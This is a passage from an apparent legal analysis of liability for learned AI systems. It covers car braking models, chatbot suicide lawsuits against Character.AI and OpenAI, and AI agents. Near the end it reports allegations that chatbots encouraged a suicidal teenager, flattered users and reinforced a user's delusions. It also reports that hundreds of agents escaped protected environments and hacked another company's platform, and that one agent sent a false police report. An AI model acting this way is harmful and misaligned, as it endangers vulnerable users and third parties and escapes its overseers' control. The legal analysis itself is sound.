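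The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the proposal in May. Except in unusual cases, the new version would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether the training data was representative, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually treat its method as unreliable. But the party offering the output can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and point to validation studies with low error rates.

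That exception is sensible, and the same approach would suit expert testimony about a model that has failed. An expert who cannot explain the model's weights can still use many well-designed tests to show how often it makes a particular mistake.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment and planned to have specialists examine it at its autumn meeting. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

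## By what standard would a learned model be judged defective?

A replay test can measure how often a learned model makes a particular mistake, but product liability law sets no fixed rate at which the model becomes defective. This already matters for automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have. Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee that such braking improves safety but could better protect pedestrians at night. When one of these cars hits someone in the dark, a court may have to decide whether the braking model was defective or merely imperfect.

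### Where the old categories strain

Manufacturing defects affect single units, such as a car with bad solder. They seldom explain a learned model's mistakes, because the factory copies the same weights into every car of the same type. A car that misses a pedestrian has usually done what any other car of that type would have done in its place. Manufacturing defects do explain a few cases, such as a corrupted download or a camera mounted at the wrong angle.

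Plaintiffs have a reason to stretch the definition of a manufacturing defect further. According to *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019), manufacturing defects are the only kind for which liability is still truly strict, because courts now decide most design and warning claims by asking what was reasonable. A plaintiff could argue that the company's design was a model that detects pedestrians, that training was the manufacturing process, and that the resulting weights departed from the design. The judge in *Benavides* called a related argument specious. If courts accepted the plaintiff's argument, nearly every error by a learned model would be a manufacturing defect, since no company intends its model to miss people. The company would then be liable even if nobody could have trained a better model.

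The meaning of "malfunction" also becomes unclear. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". Toyota intended the throttle to follow the pedal, which is easy to state. But nobody writes down what a braking model should do for every combination of light, clothing and bicycle. Engineers want the model to be right every time but know that it won't be, so a model with a known error rate has arguably performed as expected when it makes an error.

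The design defect standard fits best, although nobody designed the weights. People chose the training data, the tests the model had to pass, and the roads on which the car may use it. They usually also set a threshold, the confidence score above which the car brakes. Lowering it makes the car brake for more of the people in its path, but also for more shadows. A court can judge choices like these, and a plaintiff can propose a differently trained model as the safer alternative without saying which weights should change.

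### A person with a bicycle, at night

This example and its figures are invented. A car travelling at 40 mph hits a woman pushing a bicycle across an unlit road. The driver is not paying attention, and the automatic braking does not activate. An expert recreates the scene in 1,000 variants, changing the woman's position, her clothes and the angle of the bicycle. The model fails to brake in 40 of them. A second version, which the maker trained on more night scenes, fails in 8. But it also brakes needlessly more often in ordinary driving, 50 times per million miles instead of 20.

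Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in misses. If the variants are a random sample of scenes like this one, the true failure rates are probably about 3% to 5% for the first version and 0.4% to 1.6% for the second. These rates apply only to such scenes, not to night driving in general. An expert who picked only dark coats and awkward angles could have made both versions look far worse, so the maker would want to know how the expert chose the variants.

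The two sides would have to prove different things under each test.

| Test | What the woman would have to prove | What the maker would try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction doctrine | A miss like this ordinarily results from a defect, and other causes do not fully explain it | Even a sound model misses some people |
| Risk-utility test | A version like the second was feasible at the time of sale, was safer overall, and would have braked for her | The extra false stops do more harm than the misses they prevent |
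| Consumer-expectations test | An ordinary user would expect the car to brake here | Ordinary users have no clear expectation about braking in the dark |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of the weakness, and a warning would have changed what the driver did | It gave a warning, or the driver would have ignored one |
| Careful human driver | An attentive driver would have seen her and stopped | No driver could have stopped in time |

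Under the malfunction doctrine, she could easily rule out some of the causes that Camry owners had to deal with. Weights do not wear out, and no mechanic can repair them badly. The recorded images would show whether the camera was dirty. It is harder to show that a miss like this ordinarily results from a defect, since the better version misses people too, but the comparison helps her. Even if all 8 of the second version's failures are among the first version's 40, it would have braked in the other 32. The chance that it would have prevented a given miss is therefore at least

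(40 − 8) / 40 = 80%.

If the second version is a fair example of a sound design, a shortcoming in the first probably explains the miss. If the second version had failed in 25 variants, the minimum would be only 15 in 40, or 37.5%. The first version would still be clearly worse, but the figures alone would not be enough to show that a shortcoming in it probably explained the miss.

The expert can also run the second version on the images from the crash and see whether it brakes. But a plaintiff who does this has proved her case by comparing two designs, which the malfunction doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary. The doctrine would help her most if the maker had deleted the old model, or if there were no second version to compare it with.

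### Misses and false stops

Under the risk-utility test, the jury would weigh the misses that the second version prevents against its extra false stops. Suppose that a miss costs $1 million on average, counting injuries and deaths. Suppose also that one false stop in 200 leads to a rear-end collision costing $30,000, so that the average false stop costs $150. The second version makes 30 more false stops per million miles, at a cost of $4,500. If the 1,000 variants are typical, it also lowers the chance of a miss by 3.2 percentage points each time a car meets someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, which is worth $32,000. The second version is better if

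$32,000 × meetings per million miles > $4,500.

This holds if there is more than one such meeting every seven million miles or so, which seems very likely in a city.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a false stop. If many false stops happened on fast roads and the average cost was $5,000, the second version would be better only if there were nearly five meetings per million miles. The maker would have the best data on both quantities, and the woman's lawyers would have to get it during the lawsuit. The maker could also argue that drivers annoyed by false stops will switch the braking off, which would leave pedestrians with no protection.

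Under the consumer-expectations test, the comparison between versions hardly matters. Jurors would consider what users expect of a car that the maker advertises as braking for pedestrians, and many would expect it to brake for a woman with a bicycle. But someone hit by a car with the second version could make the same argument. The maker can reduce such claims by improving its model, but can never be sure it has done enough. Some courts also restrict the test. In California, plaintiffs can use it only when jurors' everyday experience is enough to judge the product's safety, and the maker would argue that few people have any experience of how well cameras work at night.

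A failure-to-warn claim would depend on the maker's testing. If its engineers knew the model detected bicycles poorly in the dark, the maker should have told drivers. If they never tested for it, the woman could argue that they should have, because Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe had made the danger well known. She would still have to show that the inattentive driver would have read the warning and behaved differently. The claim makes little sense for a robotaxi, which has no driver to warn.

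If the car is compared with a careful driver, the second version and the false stops are irrelevant. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 50 metres to stop. If the headlights showed the woman from 60 metres away, a careful driver would have stopped in time. If they showed her from 40 metres, a careful driver would have slowed down but still hit her. In that case the car did no worse than a person, but it might still be defective under the risk-utility test, because a better model could have detected her from further away.

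### Inferring fault from the logs

Legal scholars disagree about which of these comparisons should decide such cases. Casey argues that courts need no new standard, because they can infer fault from the accident, as they did when a barrel fell out of a flour dealer's window. His main example is a suit against General Motors. In San Francisco in December 2017, one of its Cruise cars began to change lanes, then moved back and knocked over a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued, claiming that the car itself had driven negligently.

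Autonomous cars record their surroundings in far more detail than a human witness can remember, which is the best argument for this approach. Casey found 86 accidents in California between 2014 and September 2018 in which a car was driving itself. He reports that the authorities assigned blame every time without examining the software, and that the car was at fault in only two. If the records show that a person was careless, the inquiry can often end there. If they don't, a jury may infer that the car was at fault, so the maker has a strong reason to produce any contrary evidence it has.

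Many such accidents are easy to judge, however. In May 2019, for example, a human driver rear-ended a Cruise car waiting at a red light. An accident can also be nobody's fault, so a lack of human carelessness does not prove a defect. In the bicycle example, the log would show that the car had not braked, but not whether it is acceptable for a model to miss 4% of such people.

Casey also uses the Toyota litigation to show that plaintiffs do not need a thorough review of the code. He is right that the law did not require one, but Barr's team had spent more than a year on such a review, and without it the jury would have heard much less about how the throttle could fail.

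### Judging the whole fleet

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed in 2017 judging the design of driverless cars by the fleet's record instead of a single crash, according to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*. He argues that because the cars share what they learn, a single driver is in effect driving all of them, and their overall record is the best evidence of how well the maker designed that driver. If the cars proved at least twice as safe as conventional ones, the maker would not be liable for the design of a system that was working properly. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and could do so by disclosing what the car costs to insure.

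This would give manufacturers a definite target, and would not punish a company for the few crashes that remain after it has prevented many more. Geistfeld wants federal regulations to make the target the same in every state. Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, considers the plan a comprehensive solution but doubts that such regulations will come soon.

Geistfeld would keep strict liability for malfunctions, including those caused by programming errors. The outcome of the bicycle case would therefore depend on whether the car malfunctioned when it failed to detect the woman, which is hard to determine for a learned model. If it did, the maker would pay. If the car was operating normally and the fleet is twice as safe as conventional cars, she would get nothing on the design claim, even if the maker had the second version ready and did not use it.

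Casey objects that the number two is arbitrary. By some estimates, horse-drawn vehicles had seven times the fatality rate of modern cars, so a similar rule for the first carmakers would long ago have freed the whole industry from liability for its designs. About 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads when he wrote. Halving that number would be a great achievement, but manufacturers should still have a reason to reduce the remaining 20,000 deaths.

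Self-driving cars are also hard to compare fairly with conventional cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that the average human driver has an older car with fewer safety features and drives in snow and on dangerous country roads. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. A self-driving car might also be safer than the average car only because it has automatic braking, even though the software makes it more dangerous than the same car would be without it.

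Deaths are so rare that a safety record based on them takes a long time to build. The human average that Koopman and Widen use is one death per 74 million miles, so a fleet twice as safe would average one per 148 million. To be 95% confident that its fleet had reached this level, a company would need to drive about 440 million miles without a death. When they wrote, robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, but a company changes its software many times over such a distance, and the older miles may be weak evidence about the newest version. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner.

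Even a perfect comparison would leave a problem of fairness. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They note that a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and see no reason to treat a computer differently. This is a convincing argument against complete protection from design claims. But fleet data would still be useful evidence in a risk-utility case, for example on how many crashes the false stops cause.

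Geistfeld's views may have some influence on courts. In October 2024, the American Law Institute announced that he would lead a project on AI and civil liability (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The institute's members were still discussing a draft in June 2026 (American Law Institute, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). Courts will be free to ignore the result, though many followed the institute's earlier work on product liability.

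### Treating the software as a driver

Koopman, who testified against Toyota and Ford, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want courts to judge the car much as they judge human drivers. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) asks legislatures to create a legal category of "computer driver". If a computer driver did something that would be negligent in a person, anyone it injured could sue the maker for negligence. The model statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) holds the computer driver to the standard of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) explains that this means a reasonable driver, not an average one.

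The main advantage of judging the driving rather than the software is lower cost. A product liability case about software may need several experts and months of work, which is too expensive for an injury like a broken wrist. If a robotaxi runs a red light, a jury can decide that it drove badly without learning anything about neural networks. The injured person could still bring a product liability claim where that made more sense.

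Cars that need a human supervisor are harder to judge, because the maker can blame the supervisor. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose rules for when responsibility passes from the computer to the person. Under these rules, the person could not be at fault during part of the handover. Without such a rule, a company could hand control back a second before a crash and blame whoever was in the seat.

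The word "negligence" is a little misleading here, because a company could train and test its model with every possible care and still have to pay if the car drove worse than a careful person would have. For that kind of driving, the proposal amounts to strict liability. It would also give makers little incentive to build cars that drive better than a careful person. Casey quotes the law professor Ryan Abbott, who thinks that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, their performance should be the standard.

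Under a careful-driver standard, the maker in the bicycle example could be liable for either version. A careful person does not brake hard for no reason, so the second version might be judged negligent towards the car behind, although the law usually blames the driver behind for a rear-end collision. The maker could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen the best possible balance between misses and false stops. That seems fair to the person in the crash, who did not choose the balance, but the maker of even the safest model available could keep losing cases.

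### Strict liability, or the law as it is

Other scholars would hold the maker liable without proof that anyone or anything was at fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes several versions of this approach. David Vladeck would apply strict liability to fully autonomous machines when nobody can assign fault, while Matthew Wansley would extend it to every crash of an automated vehicle.

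Under strict liability, the company would compare the two braking models itself, so a court would not have to. The company would pay for the misses and, under a broad rule, for the rear-end collisions too. If the second version lowered the total bill, the company would switch to it without waiting for a plaintiff's expert to persuade a jury. It would also have a reason to look for a third version that nobody outside the company had thought of.

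The main drawback is that the maker would also pay for crashes that no design could have prevented. Human drivers generally pay only when they are at fault, so a robotaxi that crashed half as often as people do could still cost more to insure. Higher prices would keep some passengers in more dangerous cars. A broad rule would also need an exception for people who cause their own injuries, such as a driver who speeds into the back of a parked robotaxi, so courts would again have to decide who was at fault.

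Dickinson believes the existing common law, the rules judges develop case by case, is enough. His history of the lift supports this. By 1905, courts were already applying the ordinary duty of reasonable care to passenger lifts. Legislatures also passed detailed statutes, including one in Minnesota that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Judges can adapt general rules as they learn more about a technology, whereas a statute may preserve a legislature's early mistakes.

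He accepts that negligence and design-defect law "strain" when an opaque model helps cause a crash, and gives the example of a lorry that accelerates into a traffic jam because its network misclassified the stopped cars as scenery. But he thinks courts already have several ways to respond. They can deny compensation to an injured person who cannot prove a wrong, and let her own insurance cover the loss. They can also return to a truly strict form of product liability, or infer fault from the accident.

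Courts could also adopt a new version of negligence that Mihailis Diamantis has proposed. Under his rule, an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average for everyone who performs it, including people and other AI systems. Suppose that human drivers would miss the woman with the bicycle in 3% of the variants and rival systems in 1%. If people do 90% of the driving, the limit is

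0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 1% = 2.8%.

The first version, at 4%, would fail and the second would pass. Once machines did half the driving, the limit would fall to 2% without any change in the law.

The rules on Dickinson's list give different answers in the same case, so somebody has to choose among them. The woman would receive nothing under the first and full compensation under the second. If judges choose, the process may take decades across fifty states, especially since companies tend to settle the cases that would test the law. Reviving strict liability for designs would also be a large change, even if a court made it rather than a legislature. Dickinson also describes the inference from an accident as shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, but Casey notes that in most states it only allows the jury to infer fault. Still, Dickinson's preference for waiting is reasonable while nobody has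 much experience of how any of these rules would work.

### What could replace MISRA C?

In the Toyota cases, experts used violations of the MISRA C coding rules as evidence that the code was poor. Nobody could write similar rules for a learned model's weights, because a rule such as a ban on recursion has no equivalent in a table of numbers. Standards for learned models instead concern how engineers develop and test the whole system.

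ISO 26262 is poorly suited to judging a learned model. It focuses on malfunctions and assumes that a system working as intended is safe, but a braking model can fail to detect a person without any fault in the hardware or the code. Engineers who follow it also rate each hazard partly by whether a driver could keep control of the car, which is hard to apply to a driverless car. The standard remains useful for the ordinary software around the model.

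ISO 21448, from 2022, suits the bicycle example much better. It covers "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the specification and limits on what the system can do. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as darkness combined with a bicycle, and continue until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. This is difficult because they have to estimate the risk from situations nobody has thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including how engineers select training data and check a model's performance. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has less formal agreement behind it than a full international standard.

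UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first issued in 2020, is built around the safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The biography in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) credits him with originating the standard, so he has an interest in its success. Part of a safety case for the invented braking model might look like this:

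- Claim: the car brakes in time for people who cross the road at night.
- Evidence: the model missed fewer than 1% of the people in 20,000 recorded night scenes.
- Assumption: those scenes are similar to what the cars will meet on the road.

Suppose the woman's expert finds that only 12 of the 20,000 scenes include someone pushing a bicycle, and that the model passed all 12. A model that misses 4% of such people has a 61% chance of passing 12 independent tests (0.96¹²), so we learn almost nothing from the results about her situation. The maker should have noticed the gap and could have filled it at little expense.

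A gap like this could be stronger evidence than Toyota's 81,514 violations of MISRA C, because it concerns the danger that injured her, while most of those violations had no known connection to any crash. But experts may reasonably disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, whereas a program can count violations of a coding rule. The people who write a safety case under UL 4600 also decide what "safe" means in it, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge. A company could therefore follow the standard while using a weak definition of safety.

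No general rule in the United States requires carmakers to follow these standards. Koopman and Widen contrast this with other industries where lives are at stake. They reject the complaint that standards stifle innovation, because these standards do not tell engineers which technology to use. If a court followed Judge Selna's approach to MISRA C, the jury could consider a breach of the standards even though they are voluntary. Missing paperwork would deserve little weight if the car had passed the relevant tests.

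Complying with the standards should not protect a maker completely. Dickinson quotes the 1905 treatise on lifts, according to which "the usage of others is not the sole criterion" of proper care. But an honest safety case lists the weaknesses engineers know about, and a plaintiff's lawyer will read that list to the jury. This would give companies a reason to write vague safety cases unless courts also treated vagueness as evidence against them.

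### When a better design becomes feasible

For written code, makers can do better than follow coding rules by using formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about what the program will do. Such a proof can show, for example, that a program will never crash with a memory error. These proofs have traditionally taken an enormous amount of labor. Proving the core of one operating system, seL4, correct took 20 person-years. AI models can now write many of these proofs, which should reduce the labor required.

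This changes what a plaintiff can call a feasible alternative. In 2005, Toyota could reasonably have argued that proving its throttle software free of memory errors would cost too much. In 2027, a carmaker will find that harder to argue, at least for small, critical parts of its code.

Formal verification does not help much with learned weights. To prove a program correct, engineers must state precisely what it should do, and nobody can define a woman pushing a bicycle in terms of pixel brightness. Engineers can prove narrower things, such as that the surrounding code will apply the brakes within a tenth of a second whenever the model identifies a person. If Uber had wanted to rule out the one-second delay in its software, such a proof would have done so. But it would not have helped the woman with the bicycle, because the model never identified her as a person.

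For a learned model, the feasible alternative is usually a better-trained model, and better ones come out every few months. Courts generally judge a design by what was possible when the maker sold the product. Suppose the maker sold the car in March and finished the second version of the model in September. The woman could argue that the same training was possible in March, if the night scenes and computing power were available then. The maker would reply that its engineers learned what to look for only later, and that any model would seem carelessly made when compared with its successor.

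Her argument is stronger if the crash happened in December, when the second version had been ready for three months and the maker could have installed it overnight. The date of sale then seems the wrong one to use. But American courts have rarely required makers to improve products they have already sold. That reluctance began when improving cars meant bringing every one back to a workshop.

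## Do the car cases carry over to chatbots and AI agents?

A carmaker that improves its software has to get the new version into cars it has already sold. A chatbot runs on the company's own servers, so the company can fix it for every user overnight. But a company that sells access to a program also has a defence that carmakers lack, because it can argue that it provides a service and that product liability covers only products.

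### Is software a product?

The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Intangible things, such as electricity, can also count if they are distributed and used in much the same way. Toyota's throttle program came inside a car, so nobody had to ask whether it was a product. Courts usually treated software offered on its own as a service or as information. *From Code to Courtroom*, by Berbari and Laws, cites a 2000 ruling by a federal court in Kentucky that video games were not products because they consisted of ideas and expression. Statutes in Tennessee and Ohio limit products to tangible things.

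Courts now disagree, even within California.

| Case | Software | Is it a product? |
|---|---|---|
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) | Facebook | No, it is more like a service |
| Federal social-media addiction litigation (2023) | Instagram, TikTok and others | Not decided for whole platforms, but some features can be |
| *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024) | A dating app | Yes, the whole app |
| *Neville v. Snap* | Snapchat | Too early to say, and "product or service" is a false choice |
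| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Instagram, YouTube and others | No, because nobody can touch them |

The federal social-media litigation produced the most influential approach. Families claimed that the platforms had addicted their children, and the companies answered that a platform is a service rather than a product. The judge considered whether each feature the families complained about, such as age checks or screen-time limits, resembled a tangible product in how companies distribute it and people use it. She declined to classify whole platforms. A federal court in Kansas took a similar approach to Lyft, whose app had approved a driver although his photograph did not match his licence.

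This approach is practical because a jury can decide whether an age check is badly designed without deciding what Instagram is. But it makes the result depend partly on how the lawyers write the complaint. The plaintiff in *Jacobs*, for example, challenged Facebook's design in general and lost.

The question also matters less than the companies might hope. In *K.G.M.*, the judge thought product liability law fitted social media poorly, like a "four-dimensional peg" in a three-dimensional hole, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The product claims never reached the jury, but in March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. A judge later upheld the $6 million verdict, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported.

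A plaintiff who has to rely on negligence must show that the company was careless, and she loses the use of the consumer-expectations test. Because of that test, the experts in *Benavides* did not have to explain why Autopilot had not braked.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others. Garcia said that he became addicted to the app and felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. In his last messages, he told the character that he could "come home" to it right away. It encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

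In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but Garcia could not base a product claim on what the characters said. The only claim to fail completely was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

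Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they had also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her case therefore leaves a trial judge's ruling on the allegations, which no appeal court has reviewed.

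### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had used ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they make their design and warning claims twice, once as strict product liability and once as negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, they can still pursue the negligence claims.

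The Raines' most useful allegation may be that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If this is right, OpenAI was already using the safer design in the same product. OpenAI can fairly reply that a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than despair, and that a chatbot that shuts down whenever someone mentions suicide may cut off people who need to talk.

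In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight cases, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

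Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly alleging that OpenAI had made unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also describes five new private suits from the same week. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families were still arguing their cases in San Francisco. None of the chatbot cases appears to have reached a verdict.

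### What the plaintiffs blame

The plaintiffs mostly criticise decisions that people at the companies made, and many of their complaints resemble ones from the car cases.

| Alleged fault | In the chatbot cases | A similar argument about cars |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguard | ChatGPT kept talking to users about self-harm | Toyota fitted no brake override |
| No limit on use | Character.AI did not confirm users' ages | Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads |
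| Encouraging too much trust | ChatGPT flattered users and mimicked human emotion | Tesla's publicity made drivers expect the car to brake |
| Too little testing | OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market | Toyota never reviewed the code in its monitor chip |

None of these arguments requires interpreting the model's weights. No reported ruling has required a family to explain why a model produced a particular sentence, but this is limited evidence that families won't have to, because the chatbot rulings have so far concerned only allegations. Segura and Lanphear, who defend companies against such claims, noted after the *Garcia* ruling that courts had yet to consider the product question at summary judgment, when plaintiffs need evidence.

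The National Law Review suggests that design claims may be difficult to prove because no specific piece of programming produces a given output. I doubt this will be decisive, because the safer alternative design can be outside the model, such as a second program that scans the conversation and interrupts it. An expert can test such a program by running it. The complaint about flattery is harder to prove, because the alternative would be a differently trained model and OpenAI has the training data.

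### When the user makes the final decision

A stuck throttle pushes a car forward whatever the driver wants, but a chatbot can physically hurt someone only if a person acts on what it writes. OpenAI's answer to the Raines relies on this difference. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company blamed the boy's misuse of the platform. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, but they make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

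The Autopilot litigation partly answers this argument. The *Benavides* jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a crash in which the driver had misused the system in a foreseeable way. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not foresee users in crisis, because on the day the Raines sued, it published a list of safeguards for such users that it hoped to improve.

That driver did not mean to hit anyone, so the comparison is weakest when a user deliberately harms someone else. Fortune (2025) reported in December on a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The estate says ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

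Foreseeability means something different for chatbots because the company may have a user's plans on its servers, in the user's own words, whereas a carmaker cannot know what a driver is thinking. Courts will have to decide whether a company "knows" something that its computers processed but no employee read.

Families also have to address other possible causes. By Garcia's account, a therapist diagnosed her son with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media because he didn't know the boy was using Character.AI. The company could argue that the illness came first. Garcia could respond that it got worse after her son started using the app, but such illnesses also get worse in many teenagers who never used it.

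### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Unlike a car's acceleration, a chatbot's output consists of words, and the First Amendment protects speech. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' words. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots with video games and social media, which have constitutional protection, but had not explained what relevant features they shared.

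AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the ruling. The criticism has some merit, because people use chatbots to get ideas and arguments, and a government that could freely punish a company for its model's political answers would have a great deal of power. The case settled, so whether chatbot output is speech remains an open question.

Plaintiffs can partly avoid disputes over what a chatbot wrote by suing over defects that don't depend on its words, such as a missing age check. A chatbot that never ends a conversation about suicide is a harder case, because a jury can't assess the danger without reading the conversation. A model trained to agree with people is harder still, because a court order to change the model would change what it writes.

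Companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. That makes sense for words the company's own model produced, since no other user supplied them. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* was based mainly on other arguments, so it is a weak precedent on this point.

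### What counts as safe performance?

A car's throttle should follow the pedal, but there is no agreed standard for a safe answer across everything people use ChatGPT for, including homework, tax advice, fiction and relief from loneliness. In *K.G.M.*, the judge rejected both tests for design defects partly because each person uses social media differently.

A court can still judge one behavior of a chatbot without setting a standard for the whole product. NHTSA objected to Autopilot's weak checks on drivers without first deciding how safe Teslas were in general. In *Raine*, the court can ask how a chatbot should respond to a teenager who talks about suicide, a situation that doctors and crisis lines have long experience with.

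The length of the conversation also matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model responds safely to 99.9% of messages from people in crisis. If a user sends 500 such messages and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Real failures are probably not independent, because a model continues in the style of the conversation so far. That could make the risk much higher for some users and much lower for others. A company that tests only single messages will learn little about the risk to users who talk to its chatbot for months.

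### Several companies in the chain

A driver can sue the carmaker over the finished car, even if a supplier wrote the faulty code. With a chatbot, one company may train the model, a second may build an app on it, and a third, the deployer, may offer the app to its customers. The company closest to the user may have the least money and know the least about the model.

Conway's ruling on Google is the most detailed treatment of this so far. Florida law gives two ways to hold the maker of a component liable:

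- the component was itself defective and caused the harm;
- the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app and supplied computing services the app needed to run. Conway held that this would be substantial participation if true. It would not have been enough if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. She contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case, in which a court found that a company's joint design of seats with the carmaker Saturn was not substantial participation.

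She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to Google's own research on the dangers of such models. Google said that the companies were entirely separate and that it had not created any component of the app. The case settled before a court tested either account.

If other courts follow this reasoning, a model maker that helps a customer build a companion app for teenagers will be more exposed to liability than one that sells the same access to everybody. This is partly sensible, because the first company knows what the customer is building. But it could discourage model makers from helping customers with safety. They would still be liable for a defective model under the other rule.

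### Agents that use other people's accounts

Besides writing answers, an AI agent can carry out a task by itself, often through the user's accounts. Suppose a woman gives an agent access to her email and bank account and asks it to pay her bills, and it pays a forged invoice. To the bank, she appears to have authorised the payment.

She may have no product liability claim. Product liability law mainly covers injury and property damage, and courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. The company wrote the contract, which may limit what it has to pay. If she can sue, her design argument would be that the company could have made the agent ask before paying anyone new, much like the argument about geofencing Autopilot.

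The problem is different when an agent harms a stranger. In *Irreplaceable Education Fund's Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law (2026)*, four organisations allege that hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover it. They list other incidents, including a false report that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police. They seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, so the court won't have to decide whether an agent is a defective product.

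In the July incident, the company was running the agents itself, so it had no customer to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer uses the agent. According to the technology site Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled that under federal hacking law it is a person, not the agent, who gains access to a computer. The difficulty is deciding whether that person is the user who set the goal or someone at the company that built the agent. Techdirt's writer adds that agents described as "rogue" had usually done what their operators asked, which was to reach a goal by any means. If so, the instructions and the limits on the agent look like the design choices that matter.

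### Better evidence than a Camry owner had

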